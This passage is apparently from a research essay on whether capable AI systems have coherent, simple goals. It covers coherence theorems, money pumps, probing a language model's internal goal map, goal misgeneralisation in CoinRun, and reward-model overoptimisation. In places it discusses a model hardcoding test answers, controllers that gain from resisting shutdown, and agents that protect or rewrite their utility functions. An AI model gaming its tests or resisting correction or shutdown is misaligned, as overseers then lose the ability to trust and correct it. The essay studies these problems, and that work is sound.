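- a planner that takes the move with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for every move the robot in fact makes and 0 for every other;
- a planner that takes the move with the *lowest* immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for every move the robot in fact makes and 0 for every other.

These pairs are short. Even the last two rewards don't need the 2,048-bit table, because a program can work out the robot's moves instead of storing them. The shortest compatible pair takes at most 1,010 bits, and running its planner on its reward gives the robot's policy. A short extra instruction, such as "give 1 if this is the move the policy would make", turns that policy into any of the three pairs. If each instruction takes at most 30 bits, no absurd pair takes more than 1,040. The same proof works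 for any policy, including a human's.

A similar trick can explain the same behaviour with the opposite goal. Suppose the robot hates the packing desk, but its planner always picks the worst plan for what it wants. It will go straight to the desk. This description is only a few bits longer than one in which the robot likes the desk and plans well. MacDermott and colleagues' measure has the same symmetry, because *β* can be negative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 1 bit, the same as one that always runs towards it.

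For humans, Armstrong and Mindermann argue, the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision, so a preference for simplicity would lead us away from it. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim that the sensible pair is longer is a conjecture, but the inference fails even if the sensible and absurd pairs are equally simple. Watching for longer doesn't help, because the proof holds even if we know what the person would do in every situation. Taking computing time into account doesn't solve the problem either.

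The ambiguity is harmless if we only want to predict the robot, since all these pairs give the same moves. It matters if we want to help someone get what she wants, which is what Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind. It also matters if the planner might change. With a better planner, a robot that likes the desk will still go there, but one that hates the desk will stay away.

We also don't know what a system believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly what each does for its usual patients. It then has to treat people whose blood pressure is kept at a fixed level by another drug. Two causal models fit everything the AI has seen and done. In one, the first treatment would work for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first would work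 for 80% and the second for 40%. Even if we know that the AI aims to help as many patients as possible, we can't tell which treatment it will choose, because we don't know which model it believes.

Testing the system in varied conditions can remove some of this uncertainty. Levine describes Richens and Everitt's theorem that if a system chooses well under a wide enough range of changes to its surroundings, someone who knows its utility function can work out its causal model. But he adds that inferring both the goal and the model from behaviour requires further assumptions.

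Armstrong and Mindermann call the assumptions we need about goals and planners "normative", because they concern what counts as reasonable and we cannot learn them by observing behaviour. People must already share many of them, since they often agree about what someone wants and when she is being irrational. One natural assumption is that a planner's actions usually increase its own reward, which rules out the robot that hates the desk.

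### Looking for goals inside a system

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a case in which a system's internal workings could show which goal it has. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing as if he had it. She matches his bet. She may want his money and expect to win, judging from the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. The two goals are opposites, but they lead to the same choice. If we could read the algorithm in her head, we could see whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she bets when she expects to win or when she expects to lose. But we would have to know which parts of the algorithm represent the cards and which represent Bob.

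Researchers have started to try this with language models. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, to reach a marked square on grids presented as text. On 7 by 7 grids, 97% of its moves were the best available, and on 15 by 15 grids, 79% were. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

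"Reach the marked square" therefore describes the model well, but the model's mistakes had a pattern. In some grids the model needed a key to open a door, and it always fetched the key. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key 17% of the time, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. A short description of the model would have to include this tendency to move towards the key as well as the goal.

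Arghal and colleagues then trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly, and on average it placed both the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the model's wrong moves, an average of 58% would have been right on the reconstructed grid. This suggests that many mistakes came from an inaccurate internal map rather than the lack of a goal, although with only four possible moves, some of these matches must be coincidences.

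Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or its goal was somewhere else. Changing a single layer of the network at the points in the text where they had read the map didn't affect the model's moves. The moves changed only when they altered all the layers at once, and only at certain other points in the text. They also already knew the goal, because they had put it in the instructions. Discovering an unknown goal would be much harder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that methods for explaining these systems have lagged behind the systems' capabilities.

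### Simple in which language?

The length of a description depends on the language. For any goal, however complicated, someone could design a programming language that expresses it in a single symbol. A goal's shortest descriptions in two general-purpose programming languages differ in length by at most the length of a program that translates between the languages. This limit is the same for every goal, but it can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof therefore applies only to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a reward take few bits.

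A neural network has something like its own language, made up of the features of the world it has learned to recognise. Suppose the network that controls a warehouse robot has 65,536 such features, so that 16 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. The feature the robot pursues might respond to the packing desk, the loading bay on weekdays and any table where two people are standing. A full description of that goal in English might take several pages, though the network can specify it in 16 bits. Conversely, "Keep the customers happy" is a short description for people who already have the concept of happiness, but the same goal could need a very long description in the terms of a network that has no such feature.

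Someone who predicts that advanced AI systems will have simple goals therefore has to specify the language in which those goals will be simple. If that language is the network's own, the prediction could be true even though we might find the goals impossible to state. Whether training favours goals that are simple in the network's terms is a separate question.

The choice of language matters less when the question is only whether a system has a goal at all. On the floor with a million squares, naming the goal saves about two million bits, so adding a translator of 100,000 bits would still leave most of that saving. But the same translator could easily reverse the order of two goals that take 16 bits and 40 bits. Behaviour can therefore be strong evidence that a system has a goal but very weak evidence of how simple the goal is.

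Levine mentions a theorem by Wentworth and Lorell on "natural latents", which gives conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have internal variables that can be translated into each other. If a network and its users met these conditions, its goals would be easier to express in human terms, but the theorem doesn't show that they do meet them.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and a formal measure gives an answer only after someone has chosen which goals to compare. The score does depend on this choice, but two people who agree on a language and a list of candidate goals will calculate the same score, and they can often shorten the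 list by experiment. If the manager moves the packing desk across the warehouse and the robot follows it, "reach the desk" predicts the robot's movements better than "reach square 417". If the lamp above the desk moved with it, the manager still doesn't know whether the robot is heading for the desk or the light.

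## Does growing capability push a system towards coherence?

A theorem about preferences cannot make a machine consistent, so if capable systems turn out to be consistent, something else must have caused it. People who expect this point to several causes. Engineers fix the waste they can see from inconsistency, and training rewards systems that avoid it. A system that can modify itself may repair its own inconsistencies. Rivals may drive out a system they can exploit. A system that finishes long projects has to keep pursuing the same result when things go wrong.

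### A force, not a deduction

Katja Grace argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that coherence arguments describe an incentive. Shah had shown that coherence rules out no behaviour, and Grace replied that it can still make some behaviour more likely.

On her view, a system's coherence depends on what it wants and believes as well as on what it does. She imagines an assistant program that arranges a gym membership for its user at $5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to $7 that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less access than the $5 membership gave. Some utility function fits this behaviour, such as one that assigns value to agreeing to offers. But if the program wants the user to have both a good membership and money, and weighs the two differently from one offer to the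 next, then it is giving away money it wants the user to keep, and it has a reason to change.

Grace compares this to two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple is happy sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The second car will probably drive off once its couple settles the argument.

Grace expects a system that resolves its conflicts to stay much as it was. Suppose it sometimes trades 15 blue balls for a red one and sometimes trades a red one for ten blue, losing five blue balls each time it does both. It is more likely to settle on a fixed rate of 12 than to develop an unrelated desire, such as wanting to ride a dolphin. Because it no longer wastes blue balls, it gets more of what it was already after and becomes more forcefully goal-directed. Grace offers this as a plausible guess and says that nobody knows how strong the force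 towards coherence is. It has not been strong enough to stop people from making Allais's choices.

Shah agreed with much of this. He had been arguing against the idea that intelligence alone gives a system goals. If a system already cares about something fairly simple, he accepts that coherence arguments give it a reason to pursue that thing more consistently. He and Grace ended up with similar views. The force may make a weakly goal-directed system strongly goal-directed, but the weak goals have to come from somewhere else.

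Ngo was less satisfied. Grace's argument needs preferences inside the system that are distinct from its behaviour, but she defines a preference as a tendency to act in favour of certain outcomes, which again describes behaviour. He compared utilities to a video game character's "health points"; the character dies when they run out. One could prove theorems about health points, but the theorems wouldn't help anyone design an artificial liver. Another commenter replied that doctors deciding whom to treat first would find such a number very useful. Ngo agreed, but thought that using utilities to reason about how to build an AI is like using health points to design a liver. His objection is weaker where engineers can find the conflicting parts of a system. If the gym program contained one routine that scores memberships and another that scores savings, they could see the conflict without inferring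 it from the program's purchases.

### Which preference gives way?

Omohundro expected self-improving systems to repair their own inconsistencies. AI Impacts lists conditions that have to hold, at least roughly, before a system repairs itself without outside help:

- It can detect the inconsistency, which may be a relation among thousands of preferences that it has never listed.
- The realistic chance of loss is large enough to make the repair a priority.
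- It responds to the loss by wanting to become consistent. It could instead conclude that losing the money is good, since the loss is the sum of several exchanges that it considers good.
- It is able to change its preferences.

A system's ability to rewrite itself guarantees only the last of these conditions. Even a system that meets them all may prefer an easier fix, such as refusing to pay for anything it has previously given up. This would protect it from the car dealer without removing the cycle in its preferences.

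A system that removes a cycle from its preferences has to decide which preference to give up. Suppose a city's planning system is choosing what to build on an empty plot. It prefers a playground to a clinic, the clinic to a car park, and the car park to the playground. Reversing any one of these preferences removes the cycle.

| Preference it reverses | New ranking | What it builds |
|---|---|---|
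| Car park over playground | A, B, C | Playground |
| Playground over clinic | B, C, A | Clinic |
| Clinic over car park | C, A, B | Car park |

Each repair changes one of the three preferences and makes the system consistent, so the wish to avoid waste gives it no reason to choose one repair over another. The outcome depends on how the system makes repairs, for instance whether it drops its weakest preference or its newest. Grace expects a repaired system to resemble its former self, and that is true after any of the three repairs, although each repair leads to a different building for the city.

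The system may also have a reason not to make the repair. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), the philosopher Adam Bales considers a system that has such a cycle and is training its successor. If the planning system gives its successor the first ranking in the table, the successor will pay to replace a car park with a playground. But the present system prefers the car park, so by the present system's standards the successor would be paying to make things worse. The other two repairs have the same drawback. Bales's point assumes that the system cares about what gets built, whoever builds it.

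### Would anyone exploit the inconsistency?

Bales examines the whole argument from exploitation to expected utility, as it applies to AI systems roughly as capable as people. He sets it out as three premises.

1. For each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, someone can lead an agent that violates it through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss.
2. Such AI systems will not be exploitable in this way.
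3. Knowing that they act as if they maximised expected utility helps us to predict what they will do.

Bales rejects all three premises. If the first two are true, the theorem implies that the systems will act like expected-utility maximisers. The third premise makes that conclusion useful.

The first fails at continuity, because Gustafsson found only something close to a money pump against agents that violate it. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of it. This may be unwise, but the agent is never certain to lose. The third fails for Shah's reason, unless AI systems will have utility functions of a particular kind. Bales suggests one could argue that they will have simple ones, perhaps because these are easier to compute with, but he doesn't develop the argument.

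The second premise predicts that engineers will work hard to make AI systems competent, discard the less capable ones, and use AI to improve the rest. Bales accepts that this will make systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be, but he doubts that it will remove every inconsistency. Company boards, for example, face fierce competition, yet many decide by majority vote. If Alice and Bob prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X, the board has cyclic preferences even though each director is consistent. Companies keep voting this way, so either the cycles do little harm or voting has advantages that outweigh the harm.

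An inconsistency in a system's preferences does no harm until it affects what happens. To exploit one deliberately, someone has to know about it, want to take advantage of it and have the means. For example, only someone with access to a rare mineral can exploit a preference cycle involving it. Even someone who meets these conditions may find fraud or threats easier, and those work just as well against a perfect maximiser. So engineers might protect a system better by teaching it about the stock market than by making its preferences more consistent.

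Still, boards are a fairly mild test, because they seldom vote on the same three plans repeatedly. A trading program might receive the same three offers thousands of times an hour from rivals looking for this weakness. Bales also notes that an AI adversary with access to a system's source code might find weaknesses that no human would. He concludes that exploitation will push AI systems towards resembling maximisers, mainly in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. They might, for example, be consistent in most of their dealings with people and inconsistent elsewhere.

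Training can also miss incoherence. If a warehouse program moves a pallet in circles every night, the wasted electricity will show up on the bill. But suppose a shopping assistant recommends phone A over phone B to one customer, B over C to another, and C over A to a third. If its trainers grade each conversation separately and each recommendation looks sensible, training won't penalise the cycle.

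Designers also want a system to agree with them, which is different from wanting it to be coherent. Grace mentions a program that values a red ball at 15 blue ones on Tuesdays and 10 on other days. This is consistent if the day is part of the outcome. But an owner who would never trade more than 13 blue balls for a red one has a reason to change the program, and would have the same reason if it traded 15 every day.

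Competition may even change what a system values. Omohundro (2008) expected almost all systems to protect their utility functions from modification, though he discussed some exceptions. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an advanced AI might rewrite its utility function so that it can bargain, promise and threaten more effectively. For example, an agent that values keeping its word for its own sake can make deals that others wouldn't risk with an agent known to care only about money. Miller and colleagues suggest that in very competitive environments, AI systems might develop nearly the same utility function. If so, competition would select goals for their effect on other agents, whereas a money pump penalises only inconsistency.

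### What coherence costs

Even a system with a strong incentive to be consistent has to be able to work out its choices. In *Computationally Tractable Choice* (2021), the economist Modibo Camara studied what this implies for a decision-maker who faces many decisions at once, like an investor trading dozens of assets or a shopper in a large grocery store. With 100 decisions and two options for each, there are only 200 options but about 10³⁰ combinations.

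Camara calls choices "rational" if they maximise expected utility for some continuous utility function. He calls them "tractable" if a computer can make them in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the list's length. This limit is generous, since it allows algorithms far too slow to use. He also relies on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe. If it is true, then for some problems a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but cannot find one quickly.

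His first theorem is about someone to whom it makes no difference which of two decisions brings in which payoff, as an investor doesn't mind which of two shares earned the larger dividend. Her choices can be both rational and tractable only if her utility function is a sum with a separate term for each decision:

*u*(*x*) = *f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + … + *f*(*xₙ*).

Someone with a utility function like this makes each decision as if the others didn't exist. Economists call this *narrow choice bracketing*.

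Suppose Nadia thinks a wet summer and a dry one are equally likely, and she has two choices. The first is between £40 and shares in an umbrella maker that will pay £100 if the summer is wet and nothing if it is dry. The second is between another £40 and shares in an ice-cream maker that will pay £100 if it is dry and nothing if it is wet. Nadia dislikes risk, and when she considers each choice separately, she prefers a certain £40 to an even chance of £100. So she takes the cash both times and gets £80, when the two sets of shares together would have paid her £100 whatever the weather.

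If an outcome is a list of separate payments, Nadia's choices satisfy all four axioms. But if she cares only about her total income, she has followed a dominated strategy. With two decisions, she could have checked all four combinations, but with 100 she can't check them all. A computer a thousand times faster would let her search only about ten more decisions in the same time.

Camara's later theorems drop the assumption that payoffs are interchangeable and allow some decisions to interact, but they rely on a stronger conjecture about computing. His example is a woman choosing a place to live, a sunscreen and a winter coat. The sunscreen and the coat don't affect each other, but her need for both depends on the climate. She can work out the best of each for every town, and then choose a town. This works because few of the decisions interact. Camara represents decisions as points in a network,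 with a link between any two whose effects on utility can't be separated. He proves that rational choices are tractable only if the network's Hadwiger number, a measure of how densely it is connected, grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. The choices of an investor who cares about her total income and dislikes risk don't meet this condition, because every asset interacts with every other.

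Such an investor can do better by breaking the axioms. Camara explains in *Tractable Choice* that, for many objectives, a decision-maker with limited computing time cannot guarantee herself any fixed fraction of the best possible result, however small, if her choices must fit a utility function. If they don't have to, she can guarantee at least half.

A wedding planner can use a shortcut of this kind. She has to divide the guests between two rooms and wants to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. Finding the best division can take far too long when there are many guests. But if she takes the guests one at a time and puts each one in the room that has fewer of their enemies so far, she will always separate at least half of the pairs. Suppose Ana has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Cleo, and Cleo with Dev. If the planner takes them in that order, they go into alternate rooms and she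 separates all three pairs. If Dev comes second on her list, he may join Ana, and then the planner can separate only two. So her plan depends on the order of the list, although she would prefer the first plan if she saw both. No utility function fits all these choices, but the planner is better off with her shortcut than with no workable method.

These results concern perfect consistency. Camara describes an algorithm that takes a minute on 99% of problems and would need a year on the rest, so its user stops it after a minute and picks something. He grants that this may be reasonable, but it isn't rational under the standard definition, which requires the best choice every time. A machine like this would nearly always look like a maximiser, and Yudkowsky claimed only that advanced systems would look approximately coherent. Bales adds that a system can make the calculations manageable by describing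 the world more coarsely, though it then misses details.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that no physical computer could evaluate any realistic utility function, because the variables that matter interact in too many ways. He doesn't prove this, and even if it is true, it doesn't rule out approximate maximisers. Chess programs pursue checkmate very effectively without examining every possible game.

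People do seem to bracket narrowly. *Revealing Choice Bracketing* (2020) reports experiments in which between 68% and 78% of subjects bracketed narrowly, while only 6% to 13% considered their decisions together. This fits Camara's account, though people might also bracket narrowly because they don't notice that their decisions are connected. Bales mentions observations that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. One possible reason is that a more intelligent creature notices more differences between outcomes, and so has more preferences to keep consistent.

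Camara's theorems also give little support to the idea of one simple goal. They restrict how the parts of a utility function may interact, but not how many parts it has. A shopper choosing among 500 products could have a different utility term for each and easily satisfy the theorems' restrictions.

### Do long tasks require wanting?

In 2023, AI systems did poorly at long projects and showed little sign of wanting anything. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that these were more or less the same fact. In his terms, a system "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. We wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled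 to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

A large engineering project involves many surprises. A system that changed its target at every surprise would never finish, so one that does finish must keep returning to the same target. Soares considers this link between finishing and keeping the same target almost tautological. He adds that the target need not be the one the system's trainers intended. Whether it is depends on what training produces.

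In the discussion of Soares's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that a system can be good at answering "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X. It might answer just as well if asked about Y. If a new prompt is enough to change the system's target, people control what it aims at, whereas the usual arguments for danger assume that they don't. Christiano also pointed out that AI systems were already managing longer and longer tasks, so anyone who expects wanting to come with that ability should count its absence as evidence against that view.

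One reply, taken from an earlier comment by Soares, is that the world is too complicated for anyone to plan a long project in advance. A biologist can't plan on the first day for every possible experimental result, so something has to keep reasoning as the results come in. But that could be a system that people consult again after each result. Another participant imagined a six-month project in which human reviewers rate each hour of an AI's work by how sensible it looks. The AI might then learn to pursue good ratings, or goals that extend no further than the next hour, and the project could still succeed. Reviewers would miss some good ideas that look strange, and nobody in the discussion claimed to know how much this would reduce performance.

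*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a preliminary finding that models' scores on a simple test of adaptability correlate at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of software problems. This is some evidence that coping with obstacles helps models succeed, but models that are better at one thing tend to be better at most others, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability causes the success. It also doesn't show that the models have any goal beyond the problem they are given.

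Long tasks require less consistency than expected utility theory does. A contractor who finishes every bridge she starts, despite floods and strikes, must keep the same goal while she builds, but she may still have cyclic preferences about which bridge to build next. Persistence also doesn't require a single goal. Byrnes, in a later review of Soares's post, argues that an AI could want both to finish a long project and to act with integrity, and that integrity could take priority whenever the two conflict.

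### One agent or many services?

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed an alternative to the single capable agent in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that AI could come to do everything people can do, and more, through a large collection of services, each carrying out a bounded task with limited time and resources. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could improve rapidly without any one system rewriting itself.

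In planning a hospital, for example, one service might propose layouts, a second check them for fire safety and a third estimate their costs, while people choose among the results. None of these services needs a ranking of possible futures for the world. They may well be inconsistent with one another. Suppose the layout service rejects a change that would save an hour of nurses' time for £35, while the scheduling service accepts one that saves an hour for £45. The hospital is wasting money, just as Robert would be if no single price fitted his choices. Its managers can correct this by giving both services the same price for an hour of nurses' time. This makes the hospital's plans more coherent without giving either service a goal of its own.

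The usual reply is that an integrated agent would be more useful. Services lose information when they hand work to each other, and waiting for people to choose takes time. If the ground under the hospital turns out to be wet, an agent that has followed the project from the beginning can change the foundations, budget and schedule together. Engineers can also train an integrated agent on the final result, which may produce solutions that separately trained services would miss. These are good reasons to expect people to build such agents, at least where speed matters.

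Combined services can still behave in a goal-directed way. Corporations pursue long-term aims that many of their employees don't share. If a company connects its services in a loop that keeps proposing and carrying out the next step towards higher sales, the loop as a whole pursues sales even if no service in it does. But the company wrote that goal down and can change it, which may not be true of a goal that an agent picked up in training.

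## What kind of goals does training produce?

Engineers who train a system choose a reward, but the training process produces the system's goal, so they can't simply read or change it as they could a goal written into software. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more frequent. The goal the system actually learns, its *learned objective*, can differ from the reward, although many people infer that the system will come to want a high score. Nobody may notice the difference until the system meets a situation that never came up in training.

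### What reward does

In the simplest methods, the system is a neural network that gives each available action a probability. Write π(*a* | *s*) for the probability of action *a* in situation *s*, and θ for the network's adjustable numbers. After each action, the algorithm makes the change

θ ← θ + *η* *R* ∇ log π(*a* | *s*).

Here *R* is the reward that followed, *η* is a small step size, and ∇ log π(*a* | *s*) is the direction in which to change θ to make the action more likely. A large reward makes the action noticeably more likely in that situation and in similar ones, while a reward of 0 changes nothing. The reward only multiplies the update, so the network does not need to receive it as an input, and engineers can delete the reward function after training without changing what the network does.

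In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that systems trained in this way will not, in general, aim at reward. He imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the network was computing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later works out that the button changes its network, it still has no reason to press it, because training has never strengthened any thoughts about buttons. Pressing it might even make the robot stop putting rubbish away.

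Evan Hubinger and colleagues drew a related distinction in 2019 for networks that search through possible plans. They called the reward or loss used in training the "base objective" and the goal of the network's own search the "mesa-objective".

Turner argues that systems trained to get a lot of reward need not seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies it. If the rewarded object is the only red thing in sight, systems that head for red things get just as much reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, yet most people care more about food, friends and love than about how many descendants they have.

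This reply shows that the inference is invalid, but a trained system could still seek reward. Turner expects advanced systems to care about reward to some extent, though not primarily. He has also withdrawn one of his arguments, that a system couldn't come to value reward early in training because it wouldn't yet know what reward was. Language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. When such a model cheats on a programming task by writing the expected answers into its code, the cheating alone doesn't show whether the model is seeking a high score or has just learned that this is a way to finish such tasks.

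### The agent that ran past the coin

In the simple video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to dodge monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. The agent's only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

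They then put the coin in other places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent's abilities carry over to new situations, but it uses them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent whose abilities fail to carry over gets stuck or dies.

The agent still picked up many coins by accident, because they lay in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters may explain the small difference. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

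"Move right" and "reach the wall" both describe this behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to see which description fit better. Their agent had two parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. The actor reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right. The two parts had been trained on the same reward but had learned different substitutes for the coin.

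In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which required a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent did better by going after every key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn such substitutes because they can be simpler to recognise than the real objective, or because they can come up more often, as keys do on the way to chests.

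These were small networks playing simple games, so the experiments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen, but not how often it does in larger systems. Later work has mostly been about preventing it. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them wherever they were placed.

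Levels that reveal the difference may be rarer than that. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes training in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. In a maze game where the cheese was nearly always in one corner, agents trained this way learned to go to the cheese even when only 1% of the available levels had it elsewhere. Agents trained on randomly chosen levels still went to the corner.

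Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary method that needs no rewards from the new levels. It compares the new levels with the old ones to produce two guesses about what the reward was for, and a person then chooses between them. Their agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. But all these methods need some levels in which the coin is not at the end. For a system that works in the open world, nobody can list in advance every way the intended goal might differ from what accompanied it in training.

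### Three objectives for a greenhouse

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines a "training-compatible goal set" as the set of reward functions under which the trained agent's action was the best one in every situation it visited during training. For the CoinRun agent, this set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. The goals in such a set can differ greatly in situations the agent did not visit during training.

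Suppose a controller waters tomato plants in a greenhouse. The growers tried 1, 2, 3 and 4 litres a day and rated the results 1, 2, 3 and 4. In fact the plants do best on 5 litres and die on more than 7, but nobody tested that. The pipes can deliver up to 20. Here are three objectives that fit all four ratings exactly, where *x* is the number of litres:

- A straight line, *f*(*x*) = *x*.
- A weighted average of the four ratings, in which each rating has a weight of 1/(distance from *x*)², so that nearby examples count for more. At 1, 2, 3 and 4 litres, it equals the growers' rating.
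- A curve with a false peak, *h*(*x*) = *x* + (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3)(*x* − 4)(10 − *x*)/20. The added term is zero at each of the four tested amounts.

| Objective | 4 litres | 5 litres | 8.5 litres | 20 litres | What a strong maximiser chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4 | 5 | 8.5 | 20 | 20 litres |
| Weighted average | 4 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 4 litres |
| False peak | 4 | 11 | 99 | about −46,000 | about 8.5 litres |

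If the controller can deliver only between 1 and 4 litres, it chooses 4 under all three objectives, so the growers can't tell which one it has. Once it controls the full range, two of the objectives lead it to kill the plants. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly argues that if a planning system has learned biased values, improving its predictions of the world makes it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

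The weighted average is an *interpolative objective*, which scores a new situation by averaging the scores of similar training situations. This average can't exceed the highest rating the growers gave, so the controller can't beat that rating by choosing an extreme amount. The controller also never identifies 5 litres as the better amount.

A trained network's objective would probably be complicated, unlike a paperclip maximiser's, but the greenhouse example gives no reason to find this reassuring, as people sometimes do. The straight line is the simplest of the three objectives and kills the plants, but so does the much more complicated curve with the false peak. The danger depends on where an objective has its highest values outside the training data, and a long formula can have them in a bad place as easily as a short one.

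A commenter on *AGI will have learnt utility functions* notes that a planner may apply a learned utility function to situations beyond those the function was trained on. The planner would then probably pursue some bizarre goal consistently.

Even the weighted average is safe only because litres measure similarity well here. If the controller judged the plants through a camera, a photograph of healthy plants in front of the lens might look much like the best training examples. The controller would then value the photograph as highly as the plants, and could get that value without watering anything. Limiting each day's value also doesn't limit the total. A controller that adds up daily values over the next century gains from every extra day, so it has a reason to secure its water supply and stop anyone from switching it off.

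### Searching for errors in a reward

Developers of language models often train them with a *reward model*, a network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. Like the curve in the greenhouse, it can have false peaks, where it rates an answer higher than people would. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect of searching hard for answers that a reward model rates highly. They used one large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models to imitate its ratings, and optimised answers to score highly on the smaller ones.

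One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. As *n* grew, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the large model's rating of the same answers rose and then fell. It roughly followed the formula

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would ordinarily write. If *α* were 1 and *β* were 0.2, the true rating would reach its highest value of 1.25 at *d* = 2.5, and by *d* = 5 the optimisation would have achieved nothing. Using larger reward models, or training them on more data, reduced the problem.

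In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tried to remedy this by training several reward models and optimising conservatively, for example by using the lowest score any of them gave. This almost eliminated the decline when choosing the best of *n* answers. It would work in the greenhouse too. At 8.5 litres, the lowest of the three values is 2.9, so a controller that uses the lowest value chooses 4 litres. But Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in the same year that groups of reward models reduce the problem but don't remove it, because some errors are common to every model. If the growers had been rating the leaves when they cared about the fruit, all three functions would contain that mistake.

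In these experiments the reward was wrong, whereas the CoinRun agent learned the wrong objective from a correct reward. The two problems can call for opposite remedies. Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* considers systems that exploit flaws in their reward because training has matched their desires to it too closely. It suggests that trainers might stop updating the desires at some point. But stopping early would preserve substitute goals like "move right" that more varied training might have corrected.

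### The case for simple goals

People who expect training to produce simple goals usually start from the kinds of function that neural networks tend to learn. Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues studied this in 2019 with a small network that had seven inputs, each either on or off. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸, or more than 10³⁸, possible functions that answer yes or no to each combination. When they set the network's internal numbers at random, it computed simple functions far more often than complicated ones, because many more settings produce the simple ones. If training stops at some setting that fits the data, that setting is therefore likely to produce a fairly simple function.

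Another argument is that a network which has to succeed at thousands of different tasks might save a lot of storage by learning one general method of getting results and a short description of which results to get. In the same way, a planner and a destination took fewer bits than the warehouse robot's table of moves.

A goal can also stay short while the means of achieving it become complicated. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) suggests that this may be true of intelligent systems generally. According to the paper, human objectives are probably not simple, but they are likely to become more complex slowly or not at all, while agents become much more complex as they grow more capable.

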